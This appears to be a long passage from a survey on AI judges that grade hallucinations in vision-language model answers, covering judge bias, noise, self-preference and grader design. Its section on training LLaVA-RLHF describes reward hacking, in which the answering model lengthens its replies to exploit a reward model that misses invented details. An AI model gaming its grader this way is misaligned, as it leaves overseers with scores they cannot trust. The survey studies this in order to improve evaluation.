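If the MMHal grader scores two equally good models once each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 3.0 points (2.1 × √2), so the judge's randomness alone would produce a gap of 6 points or more in about one comparison in 20. If the random changes are independent, a test with 96 answers reduces that gap to about 2.7 points, or 0.16 on the original scale from 0 to 6. By this rough estimate, the rise of 0.10 that Sun and colleagues reported for their larger model could be judge noise, while the rise of 0.29 for the smaller one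 probably isn't. The choice of questions adds uncertainty to both.

Running the grader five times on the same 20 conversations and averaging the scores would reduce the 6 points to less than 3. Grading 100 different conversations once takes the same number of calls, reduces judge noise just as much, and makes the result depend less on which conversations were sampled. Repeated runs are more useful when the test set is fixed, but they don't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

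The order of the replies can also affect graders that compare two of them, as in RefoMB. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, showed three judges 1,120 pairs of text answers in both orders. The two verdicts conflicted for 25% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% with Qwen3-4B and 76% with Llama 3 8B, though some of these conflicts were random rather than caused by the order. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that judges that see images are also sensitive to order, some much more than others. A benchmark can ask for a verdict in both orders and count conflicting pairs as ties.

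### Right words, wrong meaning

Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, collected 653 questions about images from Korean online communities. GPT-5 mini judged the replies against a checklist for each question, scoring each item 1, 0.5 or 0. One user asked about a worm-like creature in the sea off Jeju Island. Under the checklist for this question, a reply should name the species, *Dendropoma maxima*, and make clear that the creature is a snail and not a worm.

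Four people rated how appropriate the judge's scores were for 250 replies. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.82. In most of the cases with low agreement, the judge had relied on superficial keyword matching or been too lenient. Annotators complained, for example, that it gave points for matching words when the reply did not meet the requirement, or missed that an explanation was clearly insufficient.

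The true error rate may be higher than the correlation suggests. The annotators rated scores that the judge had already given, which may have made them more likely to accept those scores. The sample also contained 50 replies from each fifth of the score range, and spreading scores out this way tends to raise a correlation.

If the captions say people are packing a black SUV, a judging model could miss the error in a reply that says they are unloading it, because nearly every important word matches. A lenient judge could also accept "a vehicle full of suitcases" as close enough to a caption about people loading a vehicle.

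Choi and colleagues tried to prevent this with detailed instructions. The judge may use only the text of the reply, and must give 0 if it is uncertain. An explicit statement earns 1 and an implied one earns 0.5. To give either score, the judge must quote 10 to 60 characters from the reply and explain how they meet the requirement. The quotation makes a bad verdict easier for a person to spot, but the judge made the mistakes that annotators found even with these rules in place. The study doesn't compare the prompt with a simpler one, so the rules' effect is unknown.

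### Misread refusals and replaced judges

In *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) paired internet memes with harmful and harmless requests. A judge decided whether each reply completed the requested task. They compared four judges with human labels on 390 replies:

| Judge | Agreement with people | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 93% | 0.85 |
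| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 85% | 0.69 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning effort | 97% | 0.95 |

GPT-4.1 mini did badly mainly because it counted refusals, such as "I can't assist", as completed tasks. It was newer than GPT-4o mini and cost twice as much, so a user could not have predicted the problem from its release date or price.

Neither this study nor the one by Choi and colleagues graded hallucinations, but a hallucination grader has to interpret similar replies. "The image doesn't show which airport this is" contains no claim about the airport's name, and "There is no man in the picture" is the right reply to a question about a man who isn't there. A judge may give the wrong verdict if it treats the first as a factual answer or the second as a failure to answer.

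When a judge mistakes refusals for completions, it distorts some models' scores more than others. When Lee and colleagues showed models a meme with a harmful request, Qwen2.5-VL-32B refused 79% of the time and completed the task 18%. A version of LLaVA-1.6 refused 16% and completed 60%. If a judge counted every refusal as a completion, Qwen's completion rate would rise to 97% and LLaVA's to 76%, so the model that refuses more would appear to comply more.

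One remedy is to use a better judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with o4-mini raised agreement by four points but cost about 14 times as much. Another is to identify refusals separately before judging the rest of the reply. Lee and colleagues used a separate classifier, WildGuard, to measure how often models refused, but did not test whether its output would improve the judge's verdicts on task completion.

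With the same prompt and replies, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge would have reduced agreement from 93% to 62%. A benchmark that switched judges between two papers could therefore show a large change in performance even if the answering models had not changed.

Replacing the judging model can also do little harm. Choi and colleagues had four GPT and Gemini models judge the same 250 replies, and the correlation between any two judges' scores was between 0.86 and 0.90. But one judge can still give higher scores than another even when their scores correlate, so the tested model's score could shift when the judge changes.

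Researchers can avoid some of this by using a dated version of the judge and saving the answers they grade. When the provider withdraws that version, researchers can regrade the saved answers with the new judge and measure how much the scores change. They also need to check the new judge against human labels, because its sensitivity and specificity may differ from the old judge's.

### A preference for longer answers

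*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents M-JudgeBench, a test for judges that see images. Each of its 3,712 items has a question about an image and two responses, and the judge must choose the better response. The questions mostly require reasoning, often in mathematics or science, so the benchmark does not test hallucination grading.

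It tests for length bias in three ways. The judge has to choose a bare correct answer over a long but wrong chain of reasoning, short correct reasoning over long wrong reasoning, or long correct reasoning over short wrong reasoning. A judge that guessed would get 50% on each:

| Judge | Bare answer is correct | Short reasoning is correct | Long reasoning is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 61% | 74% |
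| GPT-5, thinking mode | 21% | 47% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4% | 34% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 61% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4% | 77% | 40% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 36% | 52% | 46% |

The last two columns measure preference for length separately from the ability to recognize the correct answer. Averaged over both tests, GPT-4.1 chose the longer reasoning 73% of the time and Qwen3-VL-4B only 32% of the time. Both were right on fewer than 60% of pairs. The direction of the bias depends on the judge, so correcting every judge against long answers would make some of them worse.

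The first column makes the problem look worse than it is for hallucination grading. Chen and colleagues built this test from questions on which no model they sampled produced a correct chain of reasoning. The judge probably couldn't solve many of these either, and had no reference answer. A judge that can't tell which response is right may reasonably prefer the one that shows its working. LLaVA-1.6 did best on this test, but its other two results are close to chance, so it probably just had less of a preference.

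Many of the same judges do well when both responses have a similar form. In another part of M-JudgeBench, one response in each pair contains an inserted mistake about what the picture shows but still reaches the correct final answer. GPT-4.1 chose the response without the mistake in 94% of these pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 90%. These questions were easier, and inserted mistakes may be more obvious than real ones, but the results suggest that judges can often detect a visual error when the responses have similar length and format.

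Text judges also differ in whether they favour longer responses. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared original responses with padded versions. Three judges preferred the padded ones, Claude leaned towards the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the longer response was more complete, all of them usually chose it. The paper also tested ways to reduce judges' biases when judging conversations. Two of the 20 combinations of judge and method gave improvements that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The larger improvement was 11.5 percentage points, for Claude.

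*MM-JudgeBias* found that extra words that added no meaning influenced judges of image tasks more than the order of the answers did. However, *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that judges' preference for more informative answers was stronger than their preference for longer ones in almost every domain. To separate length from informativeness, the paper used GPT-4o to pad the shorter answer until the two were within five words of each other in length.

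A judge's preference for detailed answers is a particular problem when detecting hallucinations. An invented dog beside a car makes a description seem more informative unless the judge checks whether the dog is in the image. Checking each claim separately should help, because the judge no longer chooses between a plain answer and a detailed one.

Chen and colleagues tried to remove length bias by training. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible next steps from each point in a solution, to produce short and long reasoning, both correct and incorrect. They then paired correct with incorrect reasoning in all four combinations of length, so a judge could not learn to choose by length alone. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B on all the length-bias tests combined were:

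| Training | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 24.7% |
| 142,000 ordinary preference pairs | 26.2% |
| The same pairs plus 13,000 from the tree search | 34.2% |
| Ordinary pairs, then reinforcement learning on a mixture of both kinds | 44.5% |

Ordinary preference data barely helped. The tree-search data helped considerably, but even the best version did worse than guessing. Judging by the percentages, about 60% of the length-bias pairs are of the hardest kind, with a bare correct answer, which keeps the combined score low. The training pairs also resemble the test pairs, so the gain on other kinds of answers could be smaller. The best version's accuracy rose from 64% to 81% on one existing test of judges and stayed at about 66% on another.

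### A preference for the judge's own family

A judge may give higher scores to its own answers, or to answers from related models, perhaps because their style is familiar. But a strong model's answers may also deserve high scores. To separate the two effects, *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which covers text, compares the judge's scores with reference judgments of the same answers. Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 8 and another model's answers 6, while the reference judgments are 7.5 and 6. The gap is 2 points in the judge's scores and 1.5 in the reference judgments, so self-preference accounts for 0.5 points.

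*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) measured this bias in the judging of image captions. All the judges tested showed some preference for their own captions, which was relatively strong for InternVL2.5-8B, Gemma 3 4B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and weaker for GPT-4o. When Qwen-based models judged one another, nine of the 12 scores showed a preference for the family. If each score were equally likely to go either way, nine or more would favour the family about 7% of the time, so this is suggestive but not strong evidence. Reference captions changed the size of Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias in most cases, but judges also preferred their own captions when they had no references.

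*MM-JudgeBias* also reports that judges tend to favour their own answers, based on the average scores that judges gave to three models. This is weaker evidence, because averages alone don't show whether a judge scored its own answers higher out of bias or because they were better.

Judges' bias toward models from their own family doesn't always affect a benchmark's conclusions. *CAREBench* (2026), a text benchmark on child safety, used three leading models as judges and also evaluated those models. It recalculated the results with each judge alone and found no strong pattern of judges failing models from their own family less often. Clear criteria for what counts as harmful may have reduced the influence of style on the judges, but the paper's test doesn't isolate the effect of the criteria.

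A model that writes the questions could introduce a similar bias. GPT-4o, CEDI's default examiner, also had the smallest distance from the annotated graphs on all three image sources in Li and colleagues' evaluation. It may simply have hallucinated less and stayed closer to the annotations than the other six models. Repeating the evaluation with another company's model as examiner would show whether the ranking depends on which model writes the questions.

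### Training a model against a grader

A grader's mistakes matter more when its scores are used for training, because the answering model can learn to exploit them. Sun and colleagues encountered this when they trained LLaVA-RLHF. They first collected 10,000 human preferences between pairs of replies, and used them to train a reward model, which sees the image and gives each reply a score. The reward model's training minimizes:

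loss = −log σ(score of the preferred reply − score of the other reply)

Here σ converts the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1, so the loss is small when the preferred reply scores much higher. The answering model then learns to write replies that maximize:

score from the reward model − β × divergence from the original model

The second term discourages the answering model from drifting too far from its starting point, and β sets how strongly. If the reward model can't detect an invented detail but tends to score fuller replies higher, the answering model can most easily improve its score by writing more.

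Sun and colleagues found that their final reward model agreed with human preferences on only 65% of held-out pairs and sometimes missed hallucinations. With ordinary training, the answering model's replies got longer but did not contain fewer hallucinations. Longer replies also tend to contain more mistakes. According to research summarized in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a model relies more on its own earlier text and less on the image as a caption gets longer.

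The remedy was to give the reward model human-written text as well as the image. For COCO photographs, this text was five captions, and for some other questions it was three explanations of the answer. The reward model had the text both while learning from the preferences and while scoring new replies. In the paper's example, the captions describe a sign for Javier's Tacos, a Mexican fast-food restaurant, but the answering model replies that the sign is unclear and guesses American fast food. With the captions, the reward model can detect the contradiction and gives the reply a score of 0.

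They also added two penalties that don't depend on the reward model's judgment. One applied when the model got a yes/no or multiple-choice question wrong, and the other grew with the number of tokens in the reply. The results for the model with seven billion parameters were:

| Training | Size of reward model | MMHal-Bench rating | LLaVA-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | None | 1.8 | 86.3 |
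| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7 billion | 1.8 | 87.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 13 billion | 1.8 | 93.4 |
| With captions and penalties | 13 billion | 2.1 | 94.1 |

LLaVA-Bench also uses GPT-4 as a judge and scores each reply relative to one written by text-only GPT-4. With the larger reward model, ordinary training raised this score by seven points but left the MMHal-Bench rating unchanged. Someone who looked only at LLaVA-Bench would have concluded that the training worked well without captions or penalties.

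Sun and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that their remedy effectively minimizes hallucinated outputs. The MMHal-Bench rating rose because GPT-4 judged the replies more informative, while the share with hallucinations stayed about the same. Accuracy (F1) on POPE's questions about objects fell slightly, from 82.7 to 81.5. Sun and colleagues also introduced the captions and both penalties together, so the table can't show which of them helped.

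Training on feedback from other models can reduce hallucination even when it is measured in a way that wasn't used in training. Li and colleagues tested four methods for reducing hallucination against the original models, using CEDI conversations about 200 images. Only RLAIF-V, which trains on such feedback, consistently reduced hallucination. The other three did about as well as the original models or worse. Testing with a different grader and different kinds of questions therefore helps show whether a model has improved or has only learned what one benchmark rewards.

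### Panels, rubrics and second judges

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges. Like a majority vote of human annotators, it helps most when its members make independent mistakes. In practice, judges share many mistakes, which limits the gain. VRIQ's two judges, for example, agreed with each other more often than with people.

Feng and colleagues measured how consistently panels compared text answers. One measure was the share of pairs for which the verdicts in the two orders conflicted. The other was the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. For example, a judge that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A cannot rank the three. They compared each panel with its most consistent member:

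| Method | Change in inconsistency, easier pairs | Change in inconsistency, harder pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of three stronger judges | 6–7% lower | 2–4% lower |
| Panel of three weaker judges | 13–15% lower | 2–4% lower |
| Debate between copies of Qwen3-4B | 158–162% higher | 69–72% higher |
| Debate between copies of Qwen3-30B | 45–50% higher | 14–20% lower |

Panels of judges helped least on the harder pairs. Debate usually made the verdicts less consistent, and shortening the debate or changing the participants' roles did not solve the problem.

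A fixed rubric worked better than the panels did on hard pairs. The judge wrote its criteria once for each question and applied them to every pair of answers, which reduced the two measures of inconsistency by 16.1% and 11.0%. Feng and colleagues suggest that judges otherwise change their criteria depending on the answers they are comparing. A rubric also needs only one extra call per question, while a panel of three triples the number of verdicts.

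These results measure consistency, and a judge can be consistently wrong. But across 13 judges, those with less consistent verdicts also made more errors on questions with known preferences, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. A rubric for hallucination grading could make verdicts more consistent by specifying whether an unmentioned detail counts as an error and what separates a "somewhat" from a "very" informative reply.

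Weighting the judges in a panel can also help. In *CAREBench*, kappa with human labels was 0.55 for a weighted panel and 0.50 for a simple average of the same judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least stable of the three judges on its own and agreed least with people, so an equal vote would have given it too much influence. Choosing weights requires human labels, and the gain here was modest.

The best protection against family preference is a judge from a company whose models aren't in the comparison. When that isn't possible, researchers can grade the same answers with judges from two companies and report both rankings. If the judges rank two models in a different order, people should label a sample of the answers on which the judges disagree. They should also label some on which the judges agree, since both judges may have made the same mistake.

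## Does it help to show the grader the image?

A grader that receives the image itself can't be misled by gaps in a description. If an answer mentions a dog at the edge of the luggage photograph, the grader can check whether the dog is there. This kind of grader also works on photographs nobody has annotated, such as those users upload.

But a grader that sees the image is also a vision-language model, so it can misperceive the image. *FINER* reports that such models hallucinate when a small mismatch appears alongside things that are in the image. A grader faces this situation when an otherwise accurate reply gets only the SUV's colour wrong. *FREAK* uses realistic images with small edits that defy common sense, and finds severe hallucination even in leading models. Both benchmarks test the models' own answers rather than their grading, but grading requires the same perception.

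Misperception matters most when the grader and the answering model make the same mistake. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are false and the grader misjudges 15 claims. If its mistakes are unrelated to the answering model's, it accepts one or two of the false claims. If both models tend to mistake a dark cushion for a cat, it might accept five, even though its overall accuracy is the same.

### SAVAA: a prompt that asks for the wrong words

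Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVAA*, propose a way to reduce hallucination by strengthening a model's attention to the image as it writes. To study which words go wrong, they use GPT-5 mini as a sighted grader. It receives the image, the question and the answer, and must list every hallucinated noun, adjective, verb or number. The prompt defines three kinds:

- an object, person or part of the scene that the image strongly indicates is absent
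- an attribute that the image clearly contradicts, such as colour, number, shape or material
- an action or state that the image rules out, such as "running" for someone who is sitting still.

GPT-5 mini must not flag function words, words that are plausible given the image, or words that the image neither confirms nor rules out. It outputs only the list of flagged words.

This instruction resembles the lenient rule for text-only graders, which is to flag only contradictions, but the rule works better with an image. A clear photograph of an empty windowsill rules out a cat sitting there, which a description rarely does. The prompt also tells the grader to accept plausible details that annotators left out, even though a strict comparison with a description would flag them.

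None of the prompt's three definitions mentions position, and "on" is a function word, so the grader could accept a telephone "on the papers" when the papers are beside it. The definitions don't mention misread text either. The output is a list of words without their locations, so "red" on the list doesn't show whether the error is the red car or the red hat.

The rule is also more lenient than the one Mickus and colleagues gave SHEEP's annotators, who marked factual claims that they couldn't verify from the image. A grader that followed the SAVAA prompt perfectly would therefore miss some of the hallucinations marked in SHEEP.

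Zhang and colleagues compare GPT-5 mini with a rule that checks words against annotations. In one answer about a child on a beach, the rule flagged "rocks" and "clouds" because the annotations included neither. But the beach had small rocks, and the answer had described the sky as free of clouds. GPT-5 mini accepted both words and flagged the mention of a striped shirt, because the child was shirtless. In another answer, the rule treated the verb in "building sandcastles" as a noun.

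They conclude that GPT-5 mini is closer to human judgment, but they support this with two examples, not a set of human labels. By GPT-5 mini's count, SAVAA reduced the hallucinated share of Qwen3-VL-8B's tokens from 5.64% to 4.85%. CHAIR's sentence-level score also improved, from 58.8% to 46.0%, so the two measures at least moved in the same direction.

### MHALO and ZINA: marking the exact words

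*MHALO* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether graders that see the image can mark the exact words that are wrong. Its benchmark has 2,155 answers: 1,000 mostly about natural scenes, with marks adapted from human annotation; 1,000 solutions to mathematical problems, with errors inserted; and 155 newly annotated answers from other datasets. It covers 12 types of hallucination, six involving perception (objects, text, numbers, colour, shape and position) and six involving reasoning (logic, calculation, knowledge, misunderstood questions, and numerical or spatial relations between objects).

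The main score counts a marked stretch as correct if it overlaps sufficiently with the reference:

overlap = tokens in both stretches ÷ tokens in either stretch

F1 = 2 × matched stretches ÷ (stretches the grader marked + stretches in the reference)

A match needs an overlap of at least 0.5. In the paper's example, an answer lists a cup, a spoon and a plate, and the cup and the plate are wrong. The grader marks only "a plate", while the reference marks "cup" and "plate". The overlap for the plate is one word out of two, so it counts as a match, and F1 is 2 ÷ (1 + 2) = 67%.

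GPT-4o did best of the nine general models, with an average F1 of 40.59%. A four-billion-parameter detector that Cai and colleagues trained for the task scored almost 13 points higher. Its training data was produced in a similar way to the test data, which probably helped. General models also scored zero whenever their output didn't match the required format, so their results partly depend on how well they followed instructions. Asking them to analyse the answer before marking it improved the results on nearly every part of the benchmark.

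*HalluScope* (2026) argues that such detectors locate errors but give little explanation that could help correct them. It trains detectors that also classify and explain each error, and these detectors have since achieved the best results on MHALO.

Wada, Matsuda and colleagues' *ZINA* splits the grading between two models and ordinary code. One model lists the wrong phrases in the answer, the code inserts tags around them, and the second model reviews each tagged phrase. Many other graders have to copy out the whole answer and insert the tags themselves, and one misplaced tag can spoil the rest. Both models in ZINA receive a long human-written caption as well as the image, because Wada and colleagues consider the image alone too unreliable.

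ZINA scored an F1 of 45.2% on VisionHall, a dataset from the same paper that contains 6,854 descriptions from twelve models, with errors marked by 211 annotators. GPT-4o scored 29.4%, but it had only three examples in its prompt, while ZINA was trained for the task. Training alone doesn't explain the gap, since a single model with the same training budget scored only 21.9% when it had to find and tag errors in one step. ZINA still misses many hallucinations, and its two stages make it slow.

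### VBackChecker: finding the claim in the picture

*Seeing is Believing* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents VBackChecker, which tries to locate in the image whatever a description refers to. If it succeeds, it outlines the matching pixels and accepts the description. Otherwise, it rejects the description and explains the conflict, for example that a tree is on the left, not the right. A person can use the outline to check whether the grader found the right thing.

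The training data contain 300,000 correct descriptions and 500,000 with inserted errors. For testing, Guo and colleagues collected 3,000 real descriptions of objects from 18 models, and three annotators labelled each one. About half contain hallucinations. None of these graders received a reference description, and the last column adds Youden's J:

| Grader | Hallucinated descriptions caught | Clean descriptions accepted | J |
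|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 31.4% | 93.9% | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o, with explanation | 53.8% | 81.6% | 0.35 |
| VBackChecker | 64.1% | 60.9% | 0.25 |
| FaithScore | 75.3% | 44.6% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, verdict only | 83.2% | 16.5% | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, verdict only | 98.8% | 0.9% | 0.00 |

VBackChecker has only seven billion parameters and matches GPT-4o on J when GPT-4o gives only a verdict, but GPT-4o does better when it explains its decision. The last two models flag almost everything and can't tell hallucinated descriptions from clean ones.

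VBackChecker's advantage is that it detects different types of error about equally well. It caught 64% of object errors and 65% of relation errors, while GPT-4o with explanations caught 62% and 39%. However, VBackChecker's false alarms would be a serious problem if the answering model hallucinated less often. If 10% of descriptions contained hallucinations, only about 15% of its flags would be correct.

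Results on POPE's yes/no questions show how a grader that sees the image can make the same errors as the model it grades. VBackChecker was right on 99.3% of the questions when the absent objects were chosen at random, but on only 70.3% when they were objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. GPT-4o with explanations fell from 98.8% to 79.9%. Answering models also tend to invent objects that often appear together, so a grader that sees the image is least reliable on the hallucinations it most needs to catch.

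Tools such as object detectors and text readers can also help a grader. *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) introduced UniHD, which extracts claims and checks them with such tools. Wada and colleagues reported that UniHD with a GPT model judged 81.9% of claims correctly. A GPT model without the tools judged 76.6% correctly, or 80.8% with two examples in its prompt, so adding the examples achieved most of the same gain.

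### An open model as judge: Gemma 3 on SHEEP

Mickus and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from 2025, as a judge on SHEEP. They gave it the image, question and answer, and it replied with one letter that stood for one of SHEEP's five error types or for no hallucination. A verdict counted as correct if it matched any annotator's label, which is generous because most answers had three annotators.

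Even so, accuracy was only 64–70% on human-written errors, depending on the language, and 40–68% on answers from the five models. The human-written answers were easier to grade partly because the writers intended the errors to be found.

Gemma 3 raised many false alarms on the answers it had preselected for annotation and missed many hallucinations in the random sample. The difference arose partly because Gemma 3 had already flagged most of the preselected answers, so few of its misses could appear among them. The random sample is therefore a better guide to the hallucinations it misses.

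The judge's instructions may have caused some of the misses. The prompt defines a hallucination as text that contradicts the image, which is narrower than the annotators' rule. It also asks for only the letter, without an explanation, and GPT-4o's results on VBackChecker's test suggest that an explanation can make a large difference.

Gemma 3 rated its own answers as less likely to contain hallucinations than the other models' answers. Its answers may have been better, since it was the largest of the five models. Its accuracy when grading its own answers was 54%, in the middle of the range for the five models, so there is no clear sign that it graded its own answers less accurately than the others.

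### Stronger models and shared errors

In April 2026, *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) tested more capable graders. Gemini 3 Pro wrote long captions for 1,000 images, including film stills, posters, charts and screenshots. Annotators corrected the factual errors and kept the rest of the wording, so the changed words show exactly where the errors were.

The researchers also planted errors in the corrected captions. A text-only model tried to find these without the image, and the researchers removed the ones it found. The remaining errors should therefore require a look at the picture. The table gives the share of wrong words that four graders caught, for errors of position and for misread text:

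| Grader | Position: real errors | Position: planted errors | Text: real errors | Text: planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 62% | 37% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 63% | 40% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12% | 56% | 26% | 86% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 14% | 69% | 38% | 89% |

The best overall F1 was 0.66 on planted errors (Gemini 3.1 Pro) but only 0.13 on real ones (Qwen3.5-397B). The overall scores on real errors may be somewhat too low, because captions without errors appear to count as zero. The shares in the table mostly avoid this problem and still show a very large gap.

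Gemini 3 Pro made the real errors by misreading the pictures, and it probably missed many of them because it misread the pictures again when it checked the captions. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 also caught few of these errors, so a judge from another company may still misread the pictures in the same way. Real errors were also rare, at about 1,700 in some 200,000 words, which makes them hard to mark precisely.

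Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 0.07 on real errors and 0.09 on planted ones. Its score on planted errors is so far below those of comparable models that the response format may be the cause, since graders had to reproduce the entire caption word for word with tags around the errors.

A newer model, GPT-6.1-sol, did much better on Shi and colleagues' HalluWord, with an average F1 of 70.5%. The two results are hard to compare because GPT-6.1-sol also helped write HalluWord's labels, while people looked for the errors in DetailVerifyBench. A grader can therefore look much better on labels written by models than on those written by people.

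### The image, the description or both

In the most direct comparison, from the VisionHall results, GPT-4o had an F1 of 29.4% with both the image and a human-written caption, and 27.0% without the image, apparently with the caption still in its prompt. The captions cover nearly everything in each picture, so the image can add little. It would probably help more if the grader had five short COCO captions instead. Wada and colleagues don't report a result for the image alone.

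An older study compared the image with a description on a broader task. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, had models score answers from 1 to 5 and choose the better of two. People had judged the same answers on general quality, not hallucination. The results for GPT-4V were:

| What GPT-4V received | Correlation with human scores | Pairs judged correctly, with ties | Pairs judged correctly, without ties |
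|---|---|---|---|
| The image | 0.49 | 64% | 77% |
| A detailed description | 0.44 | 54% | 88% |
| Neither | 0.30 | 49% | 87% |

Chen and colleagues emphasize that GPT-4V did better with the description than with the image on pairs without ties. But it did almost as well on those pairs with neither, so the description can't explain most of the advantage. The tests without the image also used only about a tenth of the data, which may have contained easier pairs. The scores are more informative, and on those the description made up for most of what GPT-4V lost without the image.

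In the same study, researchers added three steps of reasoning about the image and the instruction before the judgment. GPT-4V's correlation with human scores fell from 0.56 to 0.30 on ten of the datasets, although its reasoning contained fewer hallucinations. They suggest that a misreading in an early step can carry over into the verdict. A short explanation seems to help graders that can see the image, but longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help more.

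None of these studies tests the same grader with the image alone, the description alone, and both together, and compares all three sets of verdicts with the same human labels for hallucination. That would be the most useful test, especially with separate results for short captions and detailed descriptions.

### Cost and choice

A description is expensive to write but can be reused. Wang and colleagues paid an annotation company 17 yuan for each long caption that contained errors and 12 yuan for each accurate one, or about 15 yuan on average. A corrected caption can serve as a description. If a benchmark uses it to grade 20 models, it costs 0.75 yuan per answer.

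A grader that is given the image avoids this expense but has to process the image in every call. If it checks an answer's 20 claims one at a time, it processes the same image 20 times. Small trained detectors use less compute, but they need training data and may miss the errors of newer models.

A text-only grader with human-written reference answers is the better choice for a fixed benchmark of short questions, because GPT-4's grades closely matched people's in this setting. A photograph that a user has just uploaded usually has no description, so only a grader that is shown the image is practical.

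For long answers about annotated images, the grader needs both the image and the description, as in VRIQ. It costs less to check each claim against the description first, and show the grader the image only for claims that the description neither confirms nor contradicts.

Take the earlier example of an answer with ten claims, where the description confirms six and leaves three true details and an invented cat unsettled. If a sighted grader had the same error rates on single claims as GPT-4o with explanations had on VBackChecker's test, the expected results would be:

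| Method | True claims flagged, out of 9 | Chance of catching the cat |
|---|---|---|
| Strict comparison with the description | 3.0 | 100% |
| Sighted grader on all ten claims | 1.7 | 54% |
| Description first, then sighted grader on the other four | 0.6 | 54% |

The combination raises about two thirds fewer false alarms than the sighted grader alone, as long as the description is right about the six claims it confirms. But it still misses the cat almost half the time, and would do so more often if the grader tended to make the same mistakes as the answering model.
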